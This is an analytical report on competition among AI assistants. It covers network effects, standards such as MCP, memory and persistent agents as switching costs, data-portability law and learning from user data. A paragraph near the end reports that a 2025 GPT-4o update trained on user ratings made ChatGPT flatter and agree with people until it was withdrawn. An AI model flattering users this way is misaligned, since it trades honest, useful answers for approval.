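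Connecting five assistants to 1,000 services could take 5,000 separate pieces of software without a standard, but takes only 1,005 with one. Under a standard, each assistant and each service needs a single piece.

A shared standard also makes it much easier for a small assistant to attract services. A phone app that 2% of owners install, earning $1 a year per install, needed five million owners to cover its $100,000 yearly cost. If supporting one more assistant costs $2,000 a year, 100,000 users are enough at the same rates. The $2,000 is only an illustration, but even at ten times that amount the assistant would need a million users, and several assistants passed that number long ago.

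In Katz and Shapiro's model, leaders tend to oppose this kind of compatibility, but OpenAI supported a rival's protocol, MCP. One likely reason is that in 2025 OpenAI had no network of apps to protect and needed developers, many of whom were already using MCP.

OpenAI could still gain an advantage from whatever it adds to the standard. The software engineer Haldar, in *The Birth of a New Platform*, built a simple ChatGPT app soon after submissions opened and found that OpenAI had made up its own conventions on top of MCP. In January 2026 MCP's maintainers adopted a common way of showing interactive panels, which drew on OpenAI's work, and Claude supports it too. OpenAI is also supporting a proposed MCP standard for the events that start automatic work. The parts of its 2026 design differ a good deal in how easily a rival could match them:

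| Part of the design | What a rival assistant needs to match it |
|---|---|
| Connections to a company's data and tools | Support for MCP |
| Interactive panels | Support for the common standard, and some rewriting by developers |
| Suggestions during conversations | Its own ranking system, and enough users for companies to care |
| Subscriptions that work in other products | Many paying subscribers, and agreements with each partner |
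| Marketplace | Large contracts with businesses |

The lower rows depend more on the number of customers, so they are where a lasting advantage is most likely to come from.

### Evans's case against a ChatGPT platform

In February 2026, seven months before these launches, Evans argued that OpenAI lacked the kind of platform that Microsoft or Apple had. Windows had a loop like the smartphone's, in which software makers and buyers each had to go where the others already were. But people who use an app that calls an AI model over the internet don't know which model it is. Similarly, Snapchat's users don't care whether it runs on Amazon's computers or Google's.

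He also doubted that companies would accept the role OpenAI wanted them to play, because "no-one wants to be someone else's dumb API call". (An API lets one program send requests to another.) He pointed out that Instacart makes all its profit from advertisements. If customers order groceries through ChatGPT and never open Instacart, they don't see the ads. The companies that withheld features from their ChatGPT apps acted as this argument predicts.

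A third objection is that a simple standard connection rarely captures a complicated product. Technology companies have often tried to reduce other firms' services to small, uniform interfaces, but eventually an unusual case needs the full product and a human decision. For example, a standard connection can handle an airline's flight search but may not handle changing one leg of a trip for two of four passengers. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* also suggested this limit by recommending tightly scoped apps. Plugin extensions partly answer the objection, since a company can now put much more of its own product inside ChatGPT.

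Evans's best-known point is that a developer can build for both ChatGPT and Gemini with much less code than an iPhone app and an Android app require, and AI can write that code. That alone doesn't rule out a network effect. Nearly all popular phone apps exist on both systems, yet Apple and Google are still extremely hard to displace, because a third system can't get the apps and most people carry only one phone. ChatGPT currently has neither protection, since a third or sixth assistant can offer much the same connections, and companies can reach ChatGPT's users through their own websites and apps.

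The portable subscription is the best answer to Evans's claim that customers don't care which model an app uses, because a subscriber who saves $6 a month in a note-taking app by using an OpenAI model has a reason to care. Evans had discussed a similar idea, OpenAI's hope that a ChatGPT account would link people's other services. He agreed that this would be a network effect, but doubted that people would want to use one account for dating, house hunting and work, or that the companies behind those services would want them to. The subscription's sixteen partners, most of which make tools for work, are too few to prove him wrong.

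Agents also weaken the platform by reducing a business's need to be present on any particular assistant. A dot has its own web browser, so it can use a company's website even if the company hasn't built a plugin. That makes ChatGPT useful with far more businesses, but any rival agent with a browser can visit the same sites.

### Shopping as a second loop

Shopping could produce its own cross-side network effect. If more people shopped through an assistant, more shops would supply it with prices, stock levels and special offers, and better offers would attract more shoppers.

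In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy from some online shops without leaving ChatGPT and charged the seller a fee. OpenAI published the underlying method, developed with the payments company Stripe, as an open standard called the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Google published a rival standard in January 2026. Walmart joined Instant Checkout, but in March 2026 Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, told *Wired* that people were about a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to Walmart's website. OpenAI scaled the feature back that month and let sellers use their own checkouts. A headline in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI News & Updates* calls Walmart's ChatGPT app its "second attempt" at shopping with OpenAI.

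Digiday found little evidence that other retailers' ChatGPT apps are an effective way to sell. Some shoppers have been reluctant to give an assistant their card details. One app developer told Digiday that retailers who see their competitors in ChatGPT want to be there too. Some retailers also hope that shoppers will find the apps more easily in future, or want control over the information ChatGPT gives about them.

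Fear of missing out is a weak form of the fourth test of a durable user base, which is whether outside businesses must be present. A rough calculation shows what a strong form would need. Suppose that $2 million of a retailer's yearly sales begin in ChatGPT, and that the retailer keeps 30 cents of each dollar after paying for the goods. If it withdrew, a quarter of those shoppers would buy from a competitor, and the rest would come to its website. Leaving would cost it $150,000 in profit, so it would put up with a fee of at most 7.5% of those sales. In general:

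highest fee a business will accept = its profit margin × the share of sales it would lose by leaving

Epic could supply its game to one more player at almost no cost, and 63% of its Apple players played only on Apple devices. By this formula, a company in that position could lose more by leaving Apple than by paying its 30% commission. Retailers earn less on each sale and have many other ways to reach customers, so OpenAI's bargaining position is much weaker than Apple's. It would improve if people did most of their shopping through one assistant.

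On November 13, 2026, OpenAI tried a different approach with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets agents pay by card (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). It is initially available to Pro subscribers in the United States who have a dot. American Express, Mastercard and Visa helped build it. The agent never sees the card number, each purchase requires a security check, and businesses can accept the payments with their existing systems. OpenAI takes no cut for now, according to Owen's *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (2026).

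ChatGPT Wallet avoids the problem of critical mass, because in principle an agent can buy from any website that takes cards. Threads similarly started with connections that people had already made on Instagram. But the network of shops belongs to the card companies, and Visa and Mastercard also offer payment methods to other makers of agents. Shops can block agents, as Amazon does, and other sites may do so by accident when they screen out automated visitors. By early December, the wallet had been available to a small group of subscribers for only three weeks, so sales figures cannot yet show whether people want to shop this way.

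### From selling models to selling products

Even if no app loop develops, AI companies may find other ways to keep their customers. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the writer Akash Kapur argued this in an August 2026 essay about the business market (in *Up the Stack*).

When several companies sell the same thing, each can win customers by charging slightly less, until the price falls to the cost of production. Narayanan and Kapur think AI models fit this theory unusually well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make models with similar performance and costs, and routing software lets business customers switch between them easily. Investors may put $4 trillion to $8 trillion into AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. At a 5% profit margin, the industry would need yearly sales of $16 trillion to $32 trillion to earn that back in five years, and the higher figure is about a quarter of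 the world's economic output.

In this account, the companies' way out is to sell products that use the models. Business software has kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, partly because it is so hard to replace. OpenAI already earns more from ChatGPT than from selling direct access to its models. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Tag, an agent that works alongside teams much as a colleague would. Such an agent would learn how each team works, and Narayanan and Kapur warn that it could become like an employee the customer cannot fire, unless the customer can take that knowledge elsewhere.

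Most of the barriers they describe are switching costs, as in the displacement condition, and they find little sign of network effects. They call the GPT Store unsuccessful and Claude's plugins too limited to make switching difficult. OpenAI's September launches came a month later, but so far there is little evidence that people use them. Standards such as MCP also work against the strategy, because a company that can connect a new agent to all its existing software has less to lose by replacing the old one.

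Narayanan and Kapur expect businesses to provide most of the revenue, and several of the barriers they describe apply only to businesses. A family that uses ChatGPT for recipes and homework has no multi-year contract or staff to retrain, but it has months or years of conversations and whatever the assistant has stored about its members.

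## Memory and the cost of changing assistants

A family that has used one assistant for two years loses something by moving to another, even an equally good one, because the new assistant has no record of the younger child's nut allergy or the parents' preference for recipes that take under half an hour. The loss is the same whether or not anyone else moves, so it is part of s, the switching cost in the displacement condition.

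### Low prices first, higher prices later

Klemperer studied how companies behave when they know customers will find it hard to leave. They compete hard for new customers, often at a loss, because they will charge those customers more after they settle in. Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern "bargains-then-ripoffs".

Suppose an assistant costs $10 a month to provide, and after a year, switching to a rival would be $60 worth of trouble for the user. In the second year the company can charge $15 a month while its rivals charge $10, because switching would save the user $60 over the year, only just enough to make up for the trouble. The company earns an extra $60 that year. If several companies foresee this, each will give up as much as $60 to win the user, for instance by charging $5 a month in the first year. The user then pays $240 over two years, which is exactly what the service costs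 to provide.

In practice a company should spend less than $60. If only two in three users stay for the second year, the average extra income is $40. The company also can't tell in advance who will stay, so it has to offer the bargain to everyone, including people who take it and leave.

A free plan is a subsidy of this kind. Suppose a free user costs $12 a year to serve and one in 20 later subscribes, which is close to ChatGPT's share of paying users in early 2026. If each subscriber brings in an extra $60 because leaving is a nuisance, lock-in justifies spending only $3 on each free user. The other $9 has to come from ordinary subscription profit, advertising or investors. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year. That is about $38 for each weekly user, although much of it pays for research and data centers.

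The later price rise could also take the form of more advertisements or tighter limits on use.

Companies often have to charge old and new customers the same price. A company with many settled customers then loses a lot of income by cutting its price, so it tends to keep the price high and leave new customers to smaller rivals. Farrell and Klemperer therefore conclude that switching costs can make it easier to enter a market on a small scale but harder to take most of it.

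In May 1993, American businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free numbers when they changed phone companies. The economist Brian Viard found in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?* (2007) that AT&T lowered its toll-free prices in response. This suggests the old switching cost had raised prices overall, even though it also gave AT&T a reason to offer bargains to new customers.

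### How an assistant's memory works

The AI model that writes an assistant's replies does not normally change as a result of one user's conversations. Instead, the assistant's software keeps a store of text about the user and adds relevant parts of it to each request, so the model reads them before it answers. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes several sources for this text:

- Saved memories are facts that the user asks ChatGPT to keep, or that it saves because they seem useful.
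- ChatGPT can draw on past conversations, with no separate limit on how much it can refer to. It looks for relevant ones only when they are likely to improve a reply.
- On some plans it can also use the user's uploaded files and connected accounts, such as Gmail.
- Custom instructions are standing directions that apply to every new conversation until the user changes them.

If someone asks ChatGPT for a restaurant for Saturday, it might use a saved memory that the user is vegetarian, a complaint about a noisy restaurant from a conversation in March, an email giving the time of a friend's train, and an instruction to keep answers short. The user could type all of this into another assistant in a minute, but would have to think of it first, and do the same for the next request.

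In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a new version of memory called "Dreaming". *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it updates what it has stored as time passes. A note about an upcoming wedding, for example, should become a note about a past one. Subscribers in the United States received it first, and OpenAI planned to extend it to free users within weeks.

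The older version of ChatGPT's memory kept a list of separate facts that users could read. Caswell explains in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* that the new version writes a profile of the user that includes guesses as well as things the user said. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary it shows users may leave some of this out. That makes switching assistants a little harder, because people can't retype what they have never seen. But a wrong guess that affects every answer is a reason to start again with another assistant, so some of what users lose by switching may not be worth keeping.

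Memory is also optional. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* points out that Claude and other assistants work perfectly well without it. Each conversation then starts afresh. For someone who mainly asks unrelated factual questions, memory adds almost nothing to s.

### What a persistent agent adds

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched dots, which its *Introducing dots* describes as always-on agents. A dot has its own computer in the cloud, so it can keep working after the user closes ChatGPT. The user gives it a goal, connects the accounts it needs and decides what it may do without asking. For the first month, OpenAI did not count dots against subscribers' usage allowances, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. This was a small bargain of the kind Klemperer's theory predicts.

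At first only some of the more expensive plans included a dot, and the cheapest personal plan with one cost $100 a month. On December 2 OpenAI extended dots to the $20 Plus plan, and to personal subscribers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. It said more efficient models had made this possible. Forlini reports that one of them, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as OpenAI's earlier top model on the harder everyday tasks. Dots compete with Meta's agent, Muse, and with one from a startup called Instinct.

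A dot accumulates things that an ordinary conversation does not, starting with permission to act. A user might connect email, a calendar, health records and a bank, and decide for each one what the dot can do alone. People seem willing to give broad permissions. More than 70% of those who connected health data to ChatGPT had already chosen to let it use the data without asking each time, and in September OpenAI made that the default for new connections. Dots can also sign in to websites with passwords stored in a password manager, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026).

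A dot also has tasks in progress. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks earlier now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. In another, it searches for apartments across several websites. Someone who changed assistants halfway through either task would have to explain it again, and might miss the refund deadline.

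Finally, a dot learns how the user likes things done. A dot that sorts email, as Shipper's did, improves when the user corrects it, for example by telling it that messages from a certain client are always urgent. The user may not remember most of these corrections.

OpenAI also plans to give dots email addresses, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). A user who gives a dot's address to a school, a landlord and a plumber will have to notify all three when changing assistants, much as changing phone companies once meant printing a new toll-free number. OpenAI could make this unnecessary by forwarding messages to a former user's new agent.

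A rough estimate shows how much agents could raise s. Retyping twenty facts at half a minute each takes ten minutes. If the user values an hour at $20, that is about $3.30, or 28 cents a month over a year. Suppose switching agents means reconnecting ten accounts at six minutes each, describing eight standing tasks at 15 minutes each, and correcting the new agent 40 times at three minutes each. That takes five hours, worth $100, or more than $8 a month over a year. A rival agent would have to be worth that much more to the user to win them over.

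Shipper's test supports the idea that agents are harder to leave than conversations. His dot often dropped messages and had trouble with permissions, yet within days it became his main way of using ChatGPT. He advised heavy users of Muse, Instinct or xAI's Grok Bots that switching to a dot probably wasn't worthwhile unless they also made heavy use of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This is one reviewer's judgment, based on an early version that he considered too buggy to recommend.

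### Is memory a new kind of network effect?

Some writers go further and describe memory as a network effect in its own right. In *The Memory Wars* (2025), the computer scientist Mario Brcic calls it "Network Effect 2.0". He argues that older technology companies became stronger by adding users, while an assistant becomes stronger by learning more about each one. In his view, the value of memory grows faster than the amount stored, because the assistant can connect each new fact with all the earlier ones, and leaving would then feel like "a cognitive amputation". He noticed that for complex tasks he preferred the assistant he had used most, even when others were available.

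Brcic compares the growth in value with Metcalfe's law and with Reed's law, which counts every group that a network's members could form. Ten members can form about 1,000 groups of two or more, and 20 can form about a million. If memory followed Reed's law, an assistant that knows 20 facts about someone would be roughly a thousand times as useful as one that knows ten. That is hard to believe, because most combinations of facts, such as a person's shoe size and their sister's birthday, help with very few requests. The most useful facts, such as a person's job, family and health, probably come early, and later ones may add less and less. Brcic presents no measurements and says that researchers still need to test how the value grows.

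Even if he is right about how fast the value of memory grows, that growth would not be a network effect as economists use the term. Evans made this point in February 2026 when he called memory "stickiness". The displacement condition shows the practical difference. Suppose one user would lose $10 a month of network benefits and $3 of convenience by leaving alone, and another would lose $13 a month of stored memory and habits. The table shows how much better a newcomer's product has to be to win over each user.

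| Share of the user's contacts expected to move | Network user (b = $10, s = $3) | Memory user (b = $0, s = $13) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $13 | $13 |
| Half | $3 | $13 |
| All | −$7 | $13 |

A user who leaves alone faces the same barrier whether they would lose an assistant's memory or their contacts on a social network, but the memory barrier doesn't shrink as other users leave. An assistant protected by memory is therefore unlikely to collapse suddenly, as MySpace did. Having a billion users also doesn't help it keep any one of them. A rival doesn't need a critical mass and can start with people who have no history with any assistant.

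Memory could still favor a company that attracted users early, because their histories take time to build up. The size of this advantage depends on how heavily people use the assistant. Evans doubted that most people used ChatGPT enough to benefit from its memory, and he described memory as one of several features that the companies copy from each other to keep users. He was writing before OpenAI launched dots, which can gather information from a user's email and calendar even if the user rarely types anything.

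Memory can also discourage people from using several assistants. In the earlier example of multi-homing, a user added a second assistant because it was $4 a month better at a few jobs and cost only $1 in clutter. Suppose the first assistant's memory is worth $3 a month on those jobs, and the second starts with none. The second assistant is then only $1 better, which just offsets the clutter, so the user has no clear reason to add it. Each job the user gives to the first assistant also adds to its advantage on the next one, so memory may gradually push people toward relying on one assistant even though they are free to use two.

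### Whether memory keeps users

The management scholars Rasam Dorri and Rami Zwick (2025) give a fuller account of why memory might keep people with the same assistant. In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, they say a memory power asymmetry exists when one side of a relationship can record and recall their shared history far better than the other. A person who often asks an assistant "what did we decide last time?" may stop keeping track of past decisions and increasingly depend on the assistant's memory, while the assistant doesn't depend on theirs.

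Dorri and Zwick set out a series of untested propositions. One is that where memory is central to a service, a greater asymmetry raises switching costs and increases the leading companies' long-term share of use, unless people can easily take their histories to a rival. Another is that people benefit from an assistant's memory up to a point, after which more of it makes them feel watched and dependent. If so, too much memory could drive some users away.

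No published study appears to have measured how much memory affects whether people stay with an assistant, and both these papers leave the question to future research. It would be hard to answer from ordinary usage records, because people who like an assistant both use it more and stay longer. Long histories would therefore be strongly linked to loyalty even if memory had no effect.

An AI company could test whether memory keeps people from leaving by switching it on for a random half of its new users and counting how many in each half still used the assistant a year later. Outside researchers could make use of the fact that companies release features in some countries before others. American subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan, for example, got access to dots on September 29, and British ones on December 2. If OpenAI published its cancellations by country, researchers could check whether American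 cancellations had fallen relative to British ones. Two months is a short time for habits to form, though, and Pro subscribers are unusually heavy users.

### Attachment to a model

Some users become attached to a particular assistant and feel a loss when it changes. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which many people liked for its warm and enthusiastic tone. Users protested online. Some had built their working routines around GPT-4o, and others described losing a friend or a partner. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than to earlier kinds of technology.

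OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Thousands of people signed petitions to keep it. Even if the 0.1% applied to all 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported that month, that would be 900,000 people, or fewer than 2% of the company's 50 million subscribers.

Strong attachment therefore seems to be real but uncommon, at least among people who use general-purpose assistants. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues, including OpenAI economists, classified only 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection. Milder attachment, such as liking an assistant's sense of humor, may be much more common, but it would be harder to observe because nobody protests about it.

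Attachment is a switching cost, like brand loyalty, and it protects a company only until the company changes the product. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the users most attached to it lost their reason to stay with ChatGPT, or much of it. Some tried to recreate their companion in other assistants by copying old conversations and instructions.

More ordinary investments carry the same risk. In September 2026, OpenAI said it planned to retire the customized GPTs that people had built since 2023, and advised users to test the plugins that would replace them. Someone who has to rebuild a tool anyway might as well try building it in another assistant, such as Claude.

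### Taking memory to a rival

Anthropic and Google have both made it easy to bring a history from another assistant. Anyone with a Claude account, including a free one, can import and export memories, according to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*. Claude supplies a prompt that the user pastes into ChatGPT, asking it to list what it has stored, and the user then gives the answer to Claude. This means users don't have to start from scratch, according to Tom's Guide's *You can move your ChatGPT memory to Claude in 60 seconds*.

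This method is an adapter in Katz and Shapiro's sense, because Anthropic needed no agreement with OpenAI to offer it. OpenAI could instruct ChatGPT to refuse such requests, but that would also stop people from asking ChatGPT what it knows about them, which OpenAI encourages.

Google's tool transfers more. A user requests a copy of their data from their old assistant's company and uploads the file to Gemini, which accepts up to five gigabytes. They can then search and continue their old conversations. Google says files stored in a user's projects do not transfer.

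Neither tool is likely to carry everything. When ChatGPT writes out a user's memories on request, it may omit some of its guesses about the user, as OpenAI's own summary page does. A full history contains the raw material for those guesses, but the new assistant has to make them again and may reach different conclusions. The things that make an agent hard to leave are mostly outside these tools' scope:

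| What the old assistant has | What a user can do when moving |
|---|---|
| Facts and preferences | Import them in about a minute |
| Past conversations | Import them as a file into Gemini |
| Project files | Download them and upload them again |
| Access to email, bank and other accounts | Sign in to each one again and set new limits |
| Standing and unfinished tasks | Describe them again |
| Habits learned from corrections | Import any that the old assistant can put into words |

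Based on the earlier figures, importing facts and preferences would save less than $4 of the user's time, while replacing an agent would still take about five hours. Import tools have therefore made it much easier to leave an assistant that only answers questions, but have helped much less with one that acts on the user's behalf. A shared standard such as MCP reduces the remaining work by letting the new agent connect to the same services, but the user still has to authorize each connection.

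### The right to take data along

Since May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation has given people in the EU a right to data portability. Article 20 lets them obtain the personal data they have provided to a company, in a structured, commonly used, machine-readable format, and pass it to another company. They can also ask the first company to send it directly to the second where technically feasible. The right applies when a company processes the data automatically on the basis of the user's consent or a contract, which describes much of what an assistant does.

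The right to data portability covers only data that a person has "provided". In 2017 guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities interpreted this to include data that a company observes, such as a record of someone's activity, but not what the company infers. A user's messages to ChatGPT are therefore covered, but the profile that ChatGPT writes about the user probably isn't. The separate right of access in Article 15 does extend to inferences, although it doesn't require a format designed for reuse. This limitation matters less for AI assistants than for older software, since an assistant can read an ordinary document.

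The EU's Digital Markets Act requires more of the largest technology companies, which it calls gatekeepers. They must give users free, continuous, real-time access to the data those users supply or generate, and give the same access to any company a user authorizes. The act can cover virtual assistants, but the European Commission included none among the first 22 services it named in September 2023. It did include Google's search engine, so a European user could let another company's assistant draw on their Google searches, which would help it catch up on what Google knows about them. OpenAI would have the same duty only if the Commission also named ChatGPT.

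A continuous copy would lower s more than a one-time export does, because someone could keep the same information in two assistants and move between them from day to day. But neither law transfers the old agent's permissions to a new one. If a bank has authorized OpenAI's agent to read an account, Anthropic's agent still needs its own authorization.

### Agents that do the work of moving

An agent could also do much of the moving itself. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu consider systems that have been hard to leave because moving takes so much work, such as a company's payroll or customer records. They expect an agent to match the old system's data to the new one's format, test the connections, and run both systems side by side until the new one is reliable. They think the cost of switching will fall toward zero because it's easy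 to check whether the records arrived and the payments went through.

In their account, the remaining lock-in comes from other people's refusal to move and from information the customer can't export, such as a history of use that makes the service better. An assistant's memory could be easy or hard to move. A list of preferences is easy to copy, but what an agent has learned about which emails its user will want to see is much harder to write down and check. After switching, a user might discover only weeks later that the new agent had been hiding messages they cared about.

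Catalini, Hui and Wu also expect companies to resist. A platform can limit how fast an agent works or forbid agents in its terms of use, but these limits are hard to enforce against an agent that scrolls and clicks like a person. They predict that platforms will instead demand proof that a human is present. The outcome may depend on whether the law treats an agent as the user, in which case a company that blocked it would be blocking its own customer, or as automated traffic, which the company could refuse as it refuses other bots.

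Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure how much an agent reduces switching costs in any actual move. The same paper's main claim, that people's time to check AI's work will be scarcer than the work itself, implies another limit. Suppose an agent moves 40 regular payments to a new bank account and the user spends two minutes confirming each one. The checking takes 80 minutes, and most people would not want to skip it for a payment like their mortgage.

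OpenAI has little reason to make dots good at moving people to Claude, so Claude's agent would probably have to do it, using access that the user has just granted. An agent that is good at moving people between other services may itself become difficult to leave. A dot that watches a user's internet bill and finds a cheaper provider makes the user less tied to any internet company, but it needs the user's passwords, payment details and permission to sign contracts. A rival agent would have to earn enough trust to receive them too.

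## Whether more users make a better assistant

An assistant that remembers a child's nut allergy becomes more useful only to that child's family. If it also learned from thousands of such families how to plan meals around any allergy, every user would benefit, and the company with the most users would have the most to learn from. OpenAI would probably gain the most from this data feedback loop, since ChatGPT was the main assistant of most people in Zou's survey.

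### Learning across users and learning about one

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models two companies that improve their products by learning from customers' data. Learning across users improves the product for everyone, as when Google Maps learns about traffic from all its drivers, while learning about one user improves it only for that person, as when a smart thermostat learns when its owner gets up.

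What a company learns about one user, such as what an assistant remembers, makes leaving harder with each month of use, but it doesn't help the company attract new users. Learning across users does help attract them, and in the model, a company that wins the market this way keeps winning it because its lead in data grows each time.

This advantage differs from a telephone network's because Google keeps what it learned from a driver who has since deleted the app. In the displacement condition, the benefit of other people's data belongs in b, but it wouldn't disappear if everyone moved to a newcomer together, because they would all have to use a product with less data for a while. A lead in data, like an assistant's memory, therefore makes a sudden collapse unlikely.

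The two kinds of learning can reinforce each other. Suppose two free assistants are equally good today, and a user who leaves either one after a year would lose $60 worth of memory and habits. If most people choose assistant A, it learns faster and is worth $3 a month more than B by next year. Someone who started with B would stay with B, because switching would gain them $36 over the year and cost them $60. Anyone who foresees this should choose A now because other people are choosing it. Hagiu and Wright think Google's search engine probably benefits from a network effect of this kind, even though trying Bing costs nothing.

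A lead in data isn't always decisive, because a newcomer may have more left to learn. Suppose its product is worth $36 less to each user than the leader's in the first year and $24 more in every later year. In the model, the newcomer wins if the companies give enough weight to later years, because it can pay for an early discount out of later profits.

### How fast the returns diminish

The size of a data advantage depends on how much the product improves with more data. In many machine-learning tasks, the shortfall, meaning the share of requests that an assistant handles badly, is roughly proportional to N^−β, where N is the amount of data and a larger β means that data helps more. Ten times the data then cuts the shortfall by about 21% when β is 0.1 and 68% when β is 0.5.

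Suppose the leading assistant handles 90% of requests well, and a rival uses the same methods with a tenth of the data:

| β | Cut in shortfall from ten times the data | Requests the rival handles well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21% | 87% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 68% |

Many users wouldn't notice the difference between 90% and 87%, but few would accept 68%. The rival could close the smaller gap with a somewhat better training method. Halving the shortfall with data alone takes four times as much data when β is 0.5, and about 1,000 times as much when it is 0.1.

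*Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) lists measured values of β for several tasks. They are about 0.3 for recognizing speech and images, 0.13 for translation, and between 0.07 and 0.09 for predicting the next word or character of a text, the task on which AI assistants are built. The estimates come from *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), which covers older kinds of model and ordinary training data, not users' conversations. They are therefore only a rough guide to what an assistant gains from its users, but they suggest that extra data brings slow improvement in language tasks.

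Slow improvement can still be valuable if mistakes are serious. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, give the example of collision-avoidance systems for cars, where the last fraction of a percent of accuracy takes the most data and matters the most. Agents that spend money may be similar. Suppose the leading agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong and a user makes 20 payments a month. The user would see a mistake about every four years. With a tenth of the data, a rival's agent would make one about every three years if β is 0.1, and every 16 months if β is 0.5.

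### Evidence from web search

Researchers have measured the loop best in web search. When many people search for the same thing, skip the first result and click the third, a search engine can learn to put the third one first.

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz sorted the searches from one week in April 2020 into five groups by popularity and drew 1,000 search terms from each. It then used the same algorithm to produce results for every term at 12 levels of data, from all its records of past clicks down to 0.1% of them. People rated the results for 493 of the terms without knowing which search engine or how much data had produced them.

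For popular searches, Cliqz needed only about 20% of its data to reach its best quality, and its results were about as good as Google's. For rare searches, which people made only about once a week, Cliqz's quality was much lower and still rising when it used all its data. Google's quality was only slightly lower for rare searches than for popular ones. Rare searches made up 74% of the traffic, so a small search engine was at a disadvantage on most searches. The researchers could not tell whether Cliqz would have matched Google with enough data. Soon after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

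Another experiment in their review had a similar result. Lei, Chen and Sen worked with a smaller Chinese search engine that used data from the market leader to suggest searches. When they cut off that data for some users, clicks on the suggestions fell by 4.6%.

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects for Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They followed nearly 44,000 search terms that were new to Bing's records and measured how often people clicked on the top result as searches accumulated. They counted only the improvement that came from changes in how Bing ranked results, because people who search for a news story on its first day may behave differently from those who search later. Increasing searches for a term from 300 to 1,900 added about 1.5 percentage points to the click rate, and each further doubling added about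 half a point. They estimated that access to Google's data would raise Bing's average click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

They also tested whether users would respond to a change in quality. They had paid people to try Bing, and for some of them a browser extension reversed the order of its results. Those people rated Bing's results lower, but its market share among them fell by only about three percentage points, which could have been chance. When the researchers simulated the US desktop market with Google's data shared, Google's share stayed at 88.9%. They describe this part of their work as more speculative than the rest because it relies on strong assumptions. A US court has nonetheless ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors.

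The two studies conflict less than they seem to. If each doubling of data adds about the same improvement, Bing, with about an eighth of Google's searches, is only three doublings behind, while Cliqz was many more behind. By the same reasoning, a rival with an eighth of ChatGPT's users would be at a modest disadvantage, and a startup with a few thousand users would be at a large one.

Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, used records from Yahoo's search engine and found that more data about each user made learning across users more efficient. An assistant that knows a great deal about its users could therefore learn more from each additional one, which is a reason not to dismiss the loop.

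However, AI assistants handle rare requests differently from search engines. Cliqz relied on records of what earlier users had clicked for the same or similar searches. A language model can often answer a question nobody has asked before, because it has learned from books, websites and other text. That should make earlier users less important for answering questions. Earlier users may matter more for agents, because few books or websites explain how to get a refund from a particular store's website.

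### What assistants learn from their users

An AI company first trains a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Users' conversations can help afterwards, when the company teaches the model how to respond. In one common method, people compare two replies to the same request, and the company trains a second model to predict which reply a person would prefer. It then adjusts the first model to produce replies that the second one scores highly.

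Users supply these preferences when they pick between two replies or click the thumbs-up button. They also reveal them indirectly, for example by rephrasing a question. An agent's work can provide a clearer signal, such as whether a program passes its tests or a refund arrives. The company can then reward the model for the steps that led to success.

OpenAI may train on conversations in ChatGPT and tasks in Codex unless the user opts out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. This default applies to the free, Plus and Pro plans. If someone who has opted out rates a reply, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data unless they agree. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking individual users of Claude for permission to train on their chats and coding sessions, with the permission on by default.

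These rules mean that a company can use less data than its number of users would suggest. Much of the most demanding work happens in businesses, whose data the company can't use by default. As Evans pointed out, most ChatGPT users also send few messages, so it's unclear how much of an advantage their data gives OpenAI. Many of those messages are probably alike, and the model is unlikely to learn much from another request to make an email more polite.

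Users' ratings can even make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. ChatGPT began to flatter people and agree with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that the ratings had weakened the signal that had limited flattery. People had rewarded replies they enjoyed, including some that didn't help them.

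Data from use worked better in Cursor, a coding tool that suggests the next edit as a programmer types. In September 2025, its developers described retraining the model behind these suggestions several times a day, based on which ones programmers accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers accept or reject each suggestion immediately, which gives Cursor hundreds of millions of responses a day. An assistant may not get such clear feedback when someone asks about a rash, because that person may never find out whether the answer was right.

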